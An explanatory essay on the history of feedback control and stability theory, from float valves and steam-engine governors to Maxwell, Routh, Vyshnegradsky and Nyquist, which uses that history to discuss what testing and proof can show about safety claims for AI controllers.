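# Feedback control before stability theory, and what it suggests about safety claims for AI controllers

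## Feedback, stability and what a safety claim must show

Feedback control means steering a machine or process by measuring what it does and using the measurement to choose the next adjustment. Thermostats and cruise control both work this way. Engineers call this arrangement a feedback loop. The plant is the thing being controlled, such as an engine or a heated room, and the controller uses the measurements to determine how to adjust it.

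In *Control*, a survey of the field, Åström and Kumar (2014) write that feedback can reduce the effect of disturbances, make good systems out of bad components, and stabilize some systems that would otherwise be unstable. Its major drawback, they write, is that it can also cause instability. A feedback loop is stable if, after a disturbance, it returns to its intended state or at least stays near it. An unstable loop moves further from that state, often in growing swings, and can do so even when every part works as designed.

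### One shower, two pipes

Picture someone in a shower whose water runs a few degrees too warm. The bather feels the error, turns the mixing tap, feels the water again and turns the tap again. Tap, pipe and water make up the plant, and the bather is the controller (a thermostatic valve could do the same job). Write x(t) for the number of degrees by which the water leaving the tap at step t is too warm. If the bather answers each degree of error with a turn worth k degrees, then

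x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t).

The number k is the gain, or how strongly the bather reacts to a given error. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − k, so the error shrinks toward zero exactly when 1 − k is between −1 and 1, which means k is between 0 and 2. At k = 1, a single turn removes the error. At k = 1.5, the bather overshoots every time, but each error is half the size of the previous one, so the water soon settles.

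Now put the tap at the far end of a long pipe, so that the water on the bather's skin left the tap one step ago. The bather follows the same rule with the same gain, but reacts to an old temperature:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1).

This loop settles only if k is between 0 and 1. In the table, the water starts 4 degrees too warm, and in the delayed cases it was also 4 degrees too warm one step earlier.

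| Step | k = 1.5, no delay | k = 1.5, one step of delay | k = 0.5, one step of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | −8 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −5 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 7 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.125 | 14.5 | −0.5 |

The two columns for k = 1.5 agree at step 1, so a test that ended after one correction would show no difference between the showers. By step 5 the delayed shower is scalding, and its swings keep growing by about 22 percent a step. With a real tap, the swings would stop growing once they reached fully hot and fully cold, but the water would keep swinging between the two. Engineers who worked on engine speed regulators called sustained swings like these "hunting".

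Neither part of the delayed shower is faulty. The bather follows the same rule that worked before, and the pipe only delivers water late. Stability is a property of the whole loop, so nobody can establish it by examining the controller alone. The example also shows how a good result on one plant can mislead. Without the delay, the gain of 1.5 could rise by a third before the loop lost its stability, which looks like a decent stability margin (the amount by which the plant may differ from its model before the loop becomes unstable). One step of delay removes all of it. Control engineers use the term "unmodelled dynamics" for real behaviour, such as this delay, that the designer's equations leave out. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (Bitmead, 2025) opens with Karl Åström's warning that "the cardinal sin in control is to believe that the plant is given".

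### How long practice ran ahead of theory

People built feedback devices long before anyone analysed one. Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control* begins with the float valves of the Greek world, which it associates with Ktesibios and Philon in the third century BC and Heron in the first century AD. Greek and Arab builders used them in water clocks, oil lamps and wine dispensers. The device does not seem to have spread to medieval Europe. The first independent European feedback system was the temperature regulator of Cornelius Drebbel (1572–1633), who worked at the courts of London and Prague. A thermometer filled with alcohol or some other liquid moved a valve in a furnace flue, and the user set the temperature by turning screws.

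The next regulators controlled speed. In a centrifugal governor, spinning weights swing outwards as a shaft speeds up. Åström and Kumar date the device to windmills of 1745, and James Watt's version for the steam engine to 1788. James Clerk Maxwell's paper *On Governors*, which the Royal Society received on 20 February 1868, set out the conditions under which simple models of such machines settle. In 1840 the Astronomer Royal, George Biddell Airy, had already shown by analysis that a regulator for keeping a telescope on a star could become unstable.

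The gap before Maxwell is eighty years if one counts from Watt, more than two centuries from Drebbel, and about two thousand years from the float valves.

### The parts of a safety claim

Anyone who sells a controller claims at least that it will hold the speed or the temperature. A checkable claim includes a system, the operating conditions it will meet, a property it will have under those conditions, and evidence. For the first shower, the system is a rule with k = 1.5 joined to a particular tap. The conditions are a pipe short enough to ignore and a starting error of at most ten degrees. The property might be that the water comes within half a degree of the target in five steps. The evidence could be a log of showers or the algebra.

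Without the condition about the pipe, the claim is false. Similarly, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that when people speak loosely of a program's reliability, they always mean its reliability in a particular environment, and that the same operating system fails at very different rates at different sites. Developers of automated vehicles and similar machines call the stated conditions an operational design domain. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) treats such a domain as something from which a tester draws cases at random, and calculates how many the tester needs.

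The property must be defined just as carefully. Littlewood and Strigini would count failures per hour for a system that continuously controls something dangerous, but failures per demand for a reactor's emergency shutdown system, which acts only when something else has gone wrong. For flight controls they suggest failures per flight, since the danger is greatest at take-off and landing. Any such count depends on a specification, the exact statement of what the system must or must not do, because without one a tester cannot tell what counts as a failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, observe that software is correct or incorrect only with respect to its specification.

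### What failure-free tests show

Suppose a tester runs a system n times, independently and under its real operating conditions, and sees no failure. Let p be the unknown chance of failure in one run. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely such a record becomes, so one can look for the value of p at which it would turn up only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

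For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate; the actual rate may be far lower or even zero. A system with a failure rate above 3/n would complete n runs without a failure less than 5 percent of the time. After 300 runs without a failure, the bound is one in a hundred. Drug-safety specialists use the same arithmetic for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

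Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to tests in which people try to provoke an AI model into harmful output. If none of 520 prompts succeeds, the upper bound on the rate of harmful output is 0.57 percent, which is useful for common harms but nearly useless for rare ones. Kaur compares a model that produces harm once in a thousand prompts with one that does so half as often. The first would pass all 520 prompts about 59 percent of the time and the second about 77 percent, so a perfect result does little to distinguish them.

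The 3/n bound assumes independent trials, but successive corrections in a feedback loop depend on one another. A thousand corrections in one shower therefore count as one trial. *CORE-RL* (2026), on learned controllers, counts a whole episode as the unit for this reason, and finds that about 45 episodes without a failure show a failure rate below 5 percent at 90 percent confidence. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) does the same for AI agents. It draws a starting task at random from expected use and treats everything the agent then does as one outcome. The 3/n bound also assumes that the tester fixed n in advance, whereas developers tend to look at the results as they arrive and stop when satisfied. Li, Hays and colleagues give a bound on the chance of meeting a new kind of failure that stays valid no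 matter when the developer stops.

Stricter reliability targets require much more testing. Littlewood and Strigini quote a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of a thousand aircraft flying for thirty years would still have about one chance in ten of such a failure. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need three billion failure-free hours to show that the requirement had been met. Butler and Finelli take a target ten times stricter, one chance in a billion of failure during a ten-hour mission. They calculate that the expected wait for a single failure is over 1.1 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with ten thousand copies.

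Repairs weaken the evidence from testing further, because the earlier clean runs were of a different system. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability. They also cite data from some large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent errors early and leaves these rare ones in place.

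This holds only for the conditions the tester sampled. If the rule works in 300 randomly chosen bathrooms, the tester can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one bathroom in a hundred has a pipe long enough to make it fail. But if the tester chose all 300 from one block of flats with short pipes, the results don't show whether the rule will work in the house next door, where it may fail every time.

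### What a proof assumes

A proof can cover more cases than any tester could run. For the delayed shower, look for solutions in which the error multiplies by a fixed number r at each step. Putting x(t) = r^t into the equation gives

r² − r + k = 0,

which has two roots that add up to 1 and multiply to k. Every possible history of the shower is a combination of the two (k = 1/4, where they coincide, needs a small amendment and settles as well). The error dies away from every start only if both roots are smaller than 1 in size. Since their product is k, that is impossible once k reaches 1. For k between 0 and 1/4 both roots are positive and add up to 1, so each is below 1. For k between 1/4 and 1 they are a pair of complex numbers of size √k, which is again below 1. At k = 0 the bather never touches the tap, and at negative k the bather turns it the wrong way.

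Those lines prove the result for every starting temperature and for all later time. For plants whose equations are harder to work with, engineers often use a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases along every path of the system. Whatever the technique, whether the conclusion holds for a real shower depends on the model, the specification and a faithful implementation.

The model assumes a delay of exactly one step. With a two-step delay, the limit on k drops from 1 to about 0.62, so a gain of 0.9, correctly proved stable for one step, makes the loop unstable. The specification requires only that the error eventually die away. At k = 0.95 the loop with a one-step delay meets this requirement, but takes about ninety steps to shrink its swings tenfold. The specification doesn't limit how hot the water gets in the meantime, so a loop that meets it could still scald the bather.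 The implementation can also differ from the equation, which describes a tap that moves by exactly the intended amount. Real taps stick. Steam-engine governors had the same problem, and Bissell writes that friction in the mechanism could lead to hunting.

Littlewood and Strigini think that better techniques can greatly reduce errors in proofs. Even a correct proof, though, applies only to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. Bridge builders and mechanical engineers allow for this difference with design margins, but software has no agreed measure of stress for setting such a margin. Bitmead argues more generally that absolute guarantees are possible only in theory, because they depend on premises that engineers usually cannot verify in practice.

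Proof can cover some of a program's inputs and testing the rest. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) gives the example of a small monitoring program that receives numbers, mostly low ones. An automated solver proves that the program behaves correctly for every input below 50, and these make up 99.43 percent of the inputs it receives. The remaining inputs involve arithmetic that the solver cannot handle, so the method samples only those, and each sample is worth about 176 drawn from the whole range. This saving depends on knowing how often each input occurs, which is a premise about operating conditions.

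### AI controllers and the charge of alchemy

An AI controller is a learned system whose actions change what it will observe next. Software that steers a car is an example, and so is an agent built on a language model, if it acts on what it later observes. A program that labels photographs is not, because its label for one picture has no effect on the next picture. A coding agent edits a program, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again, and the messages it reads depend on the edits it made. The program and its tests are the plant, and the model is the controller. Such a loop could even hunt, or oscillate, if repairing one fault breaks another function and repairing that function brings back the original fault. Machine learning and control have been connected for decades. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey, traces the term "reinforcement learning"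 to the 1960s, when researchers were exploring trial-and-error methods for adaptive control and pattern recognition.

The differences are large, though. Nobody has an equation for a body of code under repair, its error is not a number of degrees, and "gain" has no obvious meaning there. Such an agent does use feedback in the literal sense, but any definition of stability for it needs an argument.

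Bitmead stresses that a new controller in a feedback loop is meant to change how the plant behaves, so data collected under the old controller may not represent the plant's behavior under the new one. For instance, recordings of careful human drivers contain few of the situations that a clumsy automated driver would get into. Testers can avoid this problem only by letting the new controller run, so that its own actions determine which situations it encounters.

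In December 2017 two researchers argued in public over how much it matters that machine learning methods work before theory explains them. Ali Rahimi, then at Google, compared current practice to alchemy in a talk accepting an award for earlier work at NIPS, the field's leading conference. Synced (2017) reported that Yann LeCun, Facebook's director of AI research, replied the next day and called the comparison insulting and wrong. LeCun's *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* argued that working devices have "almost always preceded the theoretical understanding" in the history of technology, as the telescope preceded optics and the steam engine preceded thermodynamics. He thought Rahimi's complaint was "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz". He added that researchers had neglected neural networks for more than ten years because the methods lacked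 guarantees of convergence, even though they worked.

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods are useful and asked for "simple experiments, simple theorems" that would let others learn what the experts knew, not for theory to come first. His co-speaker Recht (2017) explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that by rigour they mainly meant better experiments. Recht also corrected one of the talk's examples. A change in rounding had turned a setting of a common training algorithm from 0.999 into 1, which led to divisions by zero. He called this a software bug, not a fault of the algorithm. A theorem about the algorithm at 0.999 would still have been true, but it would not have applied to the program that ran.

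LeCun is right about the order of events, as the dates of the governor show, but his argument is about invention, not safety claims. Carnot's theory concerns how much work an engine can get from heat, and knowing it would not have stopped a governor from hunting. The theory Watt lacked for that was Maxwell's, which came eighty years later. Until then, a buyer had only trials and the maker's experience to go on. Developers now judge AI controllers mostly by tests. Formal verification would add a mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that a model of the system meets its specification. Whether AI controllers are in the same position as governors before 1868, and how far formal verification could improve it, depends first on whether anyone can write down a model of the plant and the specification.

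## Steam-engine governors and the first stability analysis

In May 1788 Matthew Boulton, James Watt's business partner, visited the Albion Mill in London and saw a device that pressed the millstones closer together as they turned faster. He described it to Watt in a letter, and by November Watt and his colleagues had designed a speed regulator for the steam engine. The first one went into service around the end of the year, according to Mayr's *The Origins of Feedback Control* (1970). Watt did not patent the governor because he saw it as a known device applied in a new place. He and Boulton tried to keep it secret by asking their first customers to keep it out of public view. Bissell dates the first copy to 1793 and writes that the governor spread through England over the next ten years.

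### How the governor works, and why it can hunt

The engine turns a vertical spindle, and two heavy balls hang from the spindle on hinged arms. The faster the spindle turns, the further the balls swing outwards and upwards. As they rise, they move a sleeve along the spindle, and a lever connects the sleeve to a valve in the steam pipe. If a mill stops half its looms, the engine gets more steam than it needs and speeds up. The balls then rise and the lever partly closes the valve, reducing the steam supply. If the looms restart, the engine slows, the balls drop and the valve opens.

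Each height of the balls corresponds to one valve opening and one speed. With half the looms stopped, the valve must stay partly closed, so the balls must stay high. They stay high only if the engine keeps running a little fast. Welbury (1903), in *The Speed Regulation of Steam Engines, Stationary and Marine*, gives the example of an engine that makes 100 revolutions a minute at full load and 105 with no load. Engineers now call this difference droop.

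Hunting comes from lag. A heavy flywheel changes speed only gradually after the steam supply changes, and the balls have momentum too. When the looms stop, the engine speeds up and the balls begin to rise, closing the valve. Once the valve passes the right amount of steam for the lighter load, the engine stops accelerating, but it is already running too fast, so the balls keep rising and close the valve further. The engine then slows. When it returns to the right speed, the balls are still too high and the valve too nearly shut, so it keeps slowing. The balls also fall late, and the valve ends up letting in too much steam. There can also be a plain delay, like the one in the shower's pipe. Welbury points out that the governor cannot control the steam already between the throttle valve and the cylinder, which must pass through the engine. Whether the swings shrink or grow depends on the sizes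 of these lags and on how strongly the valve responds.

### Remedies without theory

In *Engineering Reminiscences Contributed to "Power" and "American Machinist"*, the American engineer Charles T. Porter (1908) describes a hunting engine in unusual detail. It drove a machine he had built to dress building stone with six hammers. The load on the engine was constant, but its speed swung by about 12 percent, with one full swing every six seconds. The hammers cut deeper when they struck faster, so they left ridges in the stone about four inches apart and a fiftieth of an inch high, and the company had to employ three or four stonecutters to chisel them off.

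Porter changed the steam pressure and then the pulleys, with no effect. Three experts told him to buy a larger engine and a much heavier flywheel. He thought this unreasonable, looked at the governor again, and decided that the joints at the top of the spindle were pinching. The balls could not move until they had enough force to overcome the friction, and then they moved too far. The experts suggested a yoke to take the pressure off the joints. He fitted one and could hardly see a difference. Then he read in a pocket handbook that centrifugal force grows with the square of the speed. His governor turned at 50 revolutions a minute. At 300, a ball of one pound would pull as hard as 36 pounds did at 50, so friction would have much less effect on its movement.

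Porter's 1858 governor ran at high speed. *All About Engines*, an old popular handbook, describes the pear-shaped iron weight on its spindle, which holds the balls down so that they have to spin faster before they rise. In Thomas Pickering's 1862 design, the balls sit on flat steel springs that do the same job as the weight. According to *Farm Collector*, nobody wanted a governor that relied on gravity once makers had perfected springs, and the Judson firm stayed in business by rebuilding its standard model with lighter, disc-shaped balls and two coil springs. To counter the swings in speed, builders used a heavier flywheel or a dashpot, a piston moving in a fluid that resists quick movements much more than slow ones.

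These designs were a small part of the effort. Bennett writes in *A Brief History of Automatic Control* of thousands of governor patents in the first seventy years of the century, and of reports of hunting from its early years onwards.

Wilson Hartnell, a Leeds engineer who patented a governor in 1868, said in a lecture that Welbury quotes that before 1862 the pendulum governor "governed sufficiently well for general purposes". He considered Porter's governor more powerful but no more sensitive, and said customers did not demand prompt and excellent governing until electric lighting was well established. Welbury shows a recording he took of an engine whose speed varied by about 5 percent, and says people considered this a good result at the time. Governors were therefore considered to work if they met a fairly loose specification. Neither man counted how many engines hunted. The belief that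 most governors were satisfactory rests on testimony like theirs and on mills continuing to buy them.

The number of governors in use is also uncertain, though 75,000 is often cited. Åström's *Governors and Stability Theory* gives that figure for 1868 without a place or a source. *Feedback Control*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Illinois, gives "more than 75,000", all in England, also without a source. The figure is plausible as an order of magnitude, but it is too poorly sourced to support more than the point that governors were an ordinary industrial product by the time Maxwell wrote.

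### Telescopes, and Maxwell's equation

Swings in speed small enough for a mill to tolerate were too large for an astronomer tracking a star. Airy analyzed the telescope regulator in 1840 using a differential equation, which relates how quickly a machine's parts change speed to their positions and speeds at that moment. Jean-Victor Poncelet had tried the same approach in France in 1826 and 1836. Bennett reports that both men got stuck trying to find the conditions under which the motion would settle. Airy could not solve his equation, which was nonlinear (its terms did not grow in simple proportion to the disturbance). He stated conditions for stability in 1851, but so briefly that Bennett cannot tell how he found them.

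Maxwell came to the problem through an electrical experiment in which a coil had to spin at constant speed. Fleeming Jenkin had built a governor for electrical experiments. When its shaft ran too fast, a rotating piece rubbed harder against a loose wheel, turning it so that it tightened a brake on the shaft. When the shaft ran too slow, a hanging weight pulled the wheel back. Because the wheel kept moving as long as the speed was wrong, the design had no droop. Maxwell reports in *On Governors* that when Jenkin increased the governor's regulating power, the corrections became faster and faster until the governor broke into "a dancing motion" and the main shaft began to jerk.

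Maxwell's first step was to linearise. The force on the loose wheel depends on the square of the speed, but a governed speed stays within narrow limits, and over a narrow range a curve is nearly a straight line. He therefore wrote the force as a constant F times the excess speed. With that change he could write one equation for the machine and one for the wheel, and look for disturbances that vary in time as e^(nt). They exist only if n satisfies

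MB·n³ + (MY + FB)·n² + FY·n + FG = 0.

Here M is the moment of inertia of the machine (its resistance to a change of speed), B is that of the wheel, Y is the viscous resistance to the wheel's motion, and G is the strength of the brake. A real root n gives a disturbance that steadily grows if n is positive and dies away if n is negative. A pair of complex roots with real part a gives an oscillation whose size varies as e^(at). The machine is stable exactly when every root has a negative real part, so one can determine its stability from the signs without computing its motion over time.

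For this cubic, Maxwell found that the signs come out right when

(F/M + Y/B)·(Y/B) > G/B.

The formula shows that the governor dances because strengthening the brake without changing anything else eventually makes G too large. It also shows that hanging the weight in a thick liquid cures the dancing by raising Y. Extra inertia in the machine, the standard remedy for a mill engine, makes Jenkin's governor less stable because it reduces F/M, a result few engine builders would have guessed.

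Maxwell could not find complete stability conditions for equations above the third degree. One machine that had already been built and used combined two governors, and its equation was of the fifth degree. Maxwell found two conditions necessary for its stability, which were the stability conditions of the two governors taken separately. He could not show that meeting both was enough, and hoped that mathematicians would take up the subject.

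The mathematicians did take it up. In 1875 the University of Cambridge set the criterion of dynamical stability as the subject of its Adams Prize, with Maxwell among the examiners, and in 1877 Edward Routh won. Routh's test works for an equation of any degree. One fills in a table by simple arithmetic on the coefficients, and the number of sign changes down its first column is the number of roots with a positive real part. It also answers Maxwell's question about the fifth degree. The equation

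n⁵ + n⁴ + 2n³ + n² + 3n + 1 = 0

meets both of his conditions, but the first column of its table reads 1, 1, 1, −1, 3, 1. That is two changes of sign, and hence a growing oscillation. Passing the two separate checks is not enough.

Adolf Hurwitz found an equivalent test in Zurich in 1895 without knowing of Routh's. His colleague Aurel Stodola had asked him for help with a water turbine whose realistic model had a seventh-degree equation. Åström remarks that the French mathematician Charles Hermite had solved the problem in the 1850s and that neither Routh nor Hurwitz knew it.

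### Vyshnegradsky's condition

Maxwell and Airy had worked on regulators for scientific instruments. Ivan Vyshnegradsky, director of the St Petersburg Technological Institute and later Russia's minister of finance, instead analysed an ordinary steam engine and flyball governor. He published a summary in 1876 and full versions in Russian, German and French over the next three years.

For small disturbances his model comes down to two equations. Let ω be the excess speed of the engine and φ the extra angle of the governor's arms. Then

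J·dω/dt = −k·φ

d²φ/dt² + (b/m)·dφ/dt + c·φ = h·ω.

In the first, J is the flywheel's moment of inertia and k is the driving force the engine loses for each unit that the arms rise. In the second, b is the viscous friction in the governor and m the mass of the balls, while c measures how firmly gravity pulls the arms back and h how strongly extra speed drives them out. Looking for disturbances of the form e^(nt) again gives a cubic, n³ + (b/m)·n² + c·n + hk/J = 0. Vyshnegradsky then chose the unit of time so that the last term became 1, which leaves only two numbers to worry about:

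p³ + x·p² + y·p + 1 = 0.

The engine is stable exactly when x and y are positive and xy is greater than 1. The proof is short. Any such cubic factors as (p + a)(p² + βp + γ), and multiplying out gives x = a + β, y = aβ + γ and aγ = 1. A little algebra then shows that

xy − 1 = β·(a² + y).

If x and y are positive, the cubic has no root at p ≥ 0, so its real root −a is negative and γ is positive. The other two roots have negative real parts exactly when β is positive, which by the last equation is equivalent to xy > 1. Conversely, if the cubic is stable, then a, β and γ are positive, so x and y are positive and xy > 1.

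An engine with x = 1.5 and y = 1 has a product of 1.5, so it is stable. Solving the cubic shows that each swing is about 52 percent as large as the one before, so less than 4 percent of the disturbance is left after five swings. Suppose a mechanic then fits better bearings, which halve the viscous friction in the governor. This halves x and leaves y unchanged, so the product falls to 0.75 and each swing becomes about 51 percent larger than the last. After five swings the disturbance is about eight times its original size, unless the valve has reached the end of its travel first.

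Putting the physical quantities back in shows what else can go wrong. From the two equations,

xy = (b/m) · J · c/(hk).

The last factor is the droop, the change in speed needed to alter the engine's driving force by one unit. Each change in the table below halves the product, and a builder could have a good reason to make any of them.

| Change to the engine | What the builder gains | xy, starting from 1.5 |
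|---|---|---|
| Halve the friction in the governor | Quicker response to small errors | 0.75 |
| Double the mass of the balls | More force to move the valve | 0.75 |
| Halve the flywheel's moment of inertia | Less metal to buy and support | 0.75 |
| Halve the droop | Steadier speed as the load changes | 0.75 |

Åström lists the same four effects as Vyshnegradsky's design rules. Together they suggest that better workmanship made nineteenth-century engines worse, which holds up only in part. The practical evidence for two of the rules is good. Welbury, who had built large engines for years and whose paper contains almost no mathematics, says that a governor can be made fine enough to hold the speed within 1 percent, but that it is then liable to hunt if the flywheel is light and the load changes suddenly. Porter's three experts had recommended a heavier flywheel about twenty years before Vyshnegradsky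 published, and the theory supports their advice. But if hunting was already a familiar complaint early in the century, fine machining cannot have been its only cause.

Porter blamed friction for his hunting engine, and Welbury warns that a governor will hunt if it lacks the power to overcome the friction in its own mechanism. He tells designers to make every working part move freely, but also says that they sometimes need to add friction, preferably with a dashpot so that they can control the amount. Both pieces of advice make sense because "friction" refers to two different forces. Viscous friction, as in a dashpot, is proportional to speed and removes energy from every swing. Dry friction, as in a pinched joint, holds a part still until the force on it is large enough to move it, and the part then moves with a jerk. Vyshnegradsky's cubic includes only viscous friction.

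Furtat and Kuznetsov (2025), in *Divergence Method to Stability Study of Andronov-Vyshnegradsky Problem. Hidden Oscillations*, add dry friction to the equations. Above the old boundary, where xy is greater than 1, every disturbance still dies out, however large. Below it, dry friction can hide the instability. At x = 1 and y = 0.75, a small disturbance dies out, but a large one can persist. This engine has a limited region of attraction, the set of starting states from which it is sure to return. At x = 1 and y = 0.5, the engine is unstable. An owner who tested the first of these engines only with gentle load changes would see it settle every time, but it could start hunting if the whole mill stopped at once.

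Their calculations also show that unmodelled dynamics can help stability as well as harm it, and suggest why real engines may have behaved better than the cubic predicts. Many machines have some self-regulation, meaning that they tend towards a steady speed even without a governor. When Furtat and Kuznetsov add a little self-regulation to the model, the engine with x = 1 and y = 0.75 recovers from every disturbance.

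### How engineers did without it

For decades, most engineers had never heard of the theory. Åström quotes Bennett's judgement that for many years knowledge of the stability conditions did not spread beyond Maxwell, Airy, William Thomson, Siemens and a few others. *On Governors* would not have helped a mill owner much either, since it deals with special governors for instruments and has little on ordinary engines. The theory spread further when someone wrote it up for engineers. Stodola used Vyshnegradsky's method on his turbines in 1893, and in 1894 he published Hurwitz's test, without the proof, in an engineering journal. Max Tolle's German textbook on regulating engines appeared in 1905, and later editions included the test. Even so, Bissell finds that by the end of the nineteenth century effective governors were on sale for many purposes, while few engineers paid attention to the dynamics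 of feedback loops.

In 1903, thirty-five years after Maxwell's paper, Welbury told a meeting of marine engineers that the governor is "more a subject for experiment than for mathematics". He argued, reasonably, that the friction of a single joint can upset the most careful calculation.

Trial and error worked well on stationary engines. Anyone standing next to a hunting engine could see the fault within seconds, and it usually came back under the same load. The owner could add a dashpot, slacken a spring or fit a heavier flywheel, and find out the same day whether it had helped. A wrong guess spoiled some stone. Any comparison with AI controllers has to allow for this, because developers of a language-model agent that fails once in ten thousand tasks get much slower and less repeatable feedback.

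Engineers could not learn from experiment why a remedy worked on one engine and failed on the next. Porter had two explanations for his ridged stone, the flywheel and the joints, and could choose between them only by spending money. Welbury describes pairs of engine-driven generators built from the same patterns, each running well with its own governor after adjustment. He says that exchanging the governors would probably cause trouble. Each governor had worked well only in its own loop, and nobody could say in advance what made the difference.

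Governors worked less well on ships than on land. A marine engine has almost no flywheel, and it can suddenly lose its load when the propeller comes out of the water. On one Atlantic crossing, Welbury watched a governor respond by opening and closing the throttle two or three times, which let in steam just when the engine least needed it. Makers supplied the same apparatus for engines of every speed. Many marine engineers tried several governors, saw them fail and concluded that nobody could regulate a ship's engine. Welbury thought they were wrong, but he could not prove it from the decades of success on land.

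Electricity supply then joined engines together. When two engines drive generators on the same mains, each governor reacts to the other engine, and the load can surge back and forth between them. A specification that Welbury reprints warns that the surges may exceed the normal capacity of either engine, so that one drives the other. This can happen even if each engine has passed every trial on its own. Maxwell's two separate conditions could not exclude this kind of failure, but Routh's test can detect it if the equation is known.

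Bennett writes that as controllers multiplied in the early twentieth century, engineers were puzzled to find that one which worked well in one application or set of conditions did badly in another. The only theoretical tool then available was the Routh-Hurwitz test, which was laborious and required a value for every inertia and friction in the loop. It showed whether a loop was stable, but not how close a stable loop was to instability or what to change in an unstable one. Harry Nyquist's criterion of 1932, which works from measurements, came out of the telephone industry.

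## The telephone amplifier and stability tests based on measurement

A voice fades on a long telephone line, so telephone companies installed amplifiers along it. The first line across the United States, in 1914, had three to six of them, according to Åström's *The Feedback Amplifier*, and a 1941 coaxial cable needed 600 for 3,000 miles. Each amplifier's vacuum tubes distorted the signal a little, and the next amplifier strengthened the distortion along with the voice. In Åström's example, an amplifier's gain is 2 percent higher at the top of its range than at the bottom, and after a hundred such amplifiers in a row, the difference is sevenfold. The gain also drifted as tubes aged and battery voltages changed.

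Harold Black, who joined what became Bell Labs in 1921, first tried to get more linear tubes and failed. He then tried to subtract the distortion instead. His circuit reduced the output to the size of the input and subtracted the input, leaving only the distortion. A second amplifier used this to cancel the distortion in the first. Kline writes in *Harold Black and the Negative-Feedback Amplifier* that the necessary balances were hard to achieve and maintain. On 2 August 1927, on the ferry across the Hudson to work, Black sketched a different circuit on a page of *The New York Times*. It fed part of the output back to the input with its sign reversed.

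Suppose the amplifier multiplies a voltage by μ, and the feedback path returns β times the output to the input. An input e then produces an output E = μ(e + βE), so

E/e = μ/(1 − μβ).

With μ = 10,000 and β = −0.01, the whole circuit multiplies the input by 99.0. If the tubes lose half their gain, it still multiplies the input by 98.0. The designer gives up most of the gain so that what remains depends almost entirely on β, which is set by resistors and other parts that hardly change. Black (1934), in *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers*, reported reducing the energy of the distortion by a factor of 10,000.

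### Why engineers distrusted it

The circuit could also "sing", the telephone engineers' word for starting to oscillate. Black applied for a patent in 1928 and waited more than nine years for it. In a memoir that Åström quotes, he recalled that the Patent Office cited technical papers claiming that nobody could connect an output back to an input unless the loop gain was less than one. The loop gain, μβ, is the factor by which a signal grows in one trip round the loop, and Black's was between 100 and about 300. The British patent office treated the application like one for a perpetual-motion machine. Black's side eventually overcame the objections with evidence that 70 of the amplifiers were working.

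The examiners' doubt was reasonable, even though the amplifiers worked. Harry Nyquist, a physicist at AT&T, later described the puzzle. If one trip round the loop multiplies a current by −10, then a current of 1 becomes −10, then 100, then −1,000, and it is hard to see how such a series could have a finite sum. Nyquist explained that these numbers describe steady currents that have had unlimited time to build up. At any given moment, most of the later terms have barely begun to grow, and the sum of the currents actually present can die away.

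Black at first suspected that an amplifier would sing, or oscillate on its own, whenever a signal at some frequency came back around the feedback loop in phase and at least as strong as before. His experiments suggested that this condition didn't fully explain singing. In May 1928 he met Nyquist and other engineers to discuss a new cable system. Nyquist thought Black's design rule was too strict and set out to find the right one.

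### Nyquist's test

Nyquist (1932), in *Regeneration Theory*, gave a rule that an engineer can apply to an amplifier on a bench. His plot had its critical point at +1. Hendrik Bode, a Bell Labs mathematician, later moved it to −1 by leaving the deliberate sign reversal out of the measurement. The steps here use Bode's convention.

1. Open the loop at one point and connect each loose end to a load like the one it normally has.
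2. Feed a steady tone into one end. A tone of the same frequency comes out at the other, larger or smaller and somewhat late. Record the ratio of the sizes and the lag, counting a full cycle as 360 degrees.
3. Mark a point on paper at that distance from the origin and in the direction given by the lag.
4. Repeat from the lowest frequencies up to those at which almost nothing comes through. Join the points, and add the curve's mirror image in the horizontal axis to close it.
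5. Stand, in imagination, at −1 and turn to follow a point that travels once round the whole curve. If the turns cancel out, the amplifier will be stable when the loop is closed. If they don't, it will sing.

The point −1 stands for a tone that returns at its original size but half a cycle late. The sign reversal puts the tone back in step, so it can sustain itself indefinitely.

The reason for counting turns goes back to the roots that Maxwell studied. Write L(s) for the loop's response to a signal that varies as e^(st). The closed loop has a growing disturbance if 1 + L(s) = 0 for some s with a positive real part. Now let s travel round a path that encloses every such value. For each root inside the path, 1 + L(s) makes one full turn around zero, which is the same as L(s) turning once around −1. The far part of the path adds nothing, because no real amplifier responds to unlimited frequencies.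 That leaves the part where s is purely imaginary, and there e^(st) is an ordinary steady tone. An engineer can therefore detect a growing oscillation without ever producing one. (This version assumes that the opened loop is stable. If it isn't, the curve must circle −1 once, in the right direction, for each unstable root of the opened loop.)

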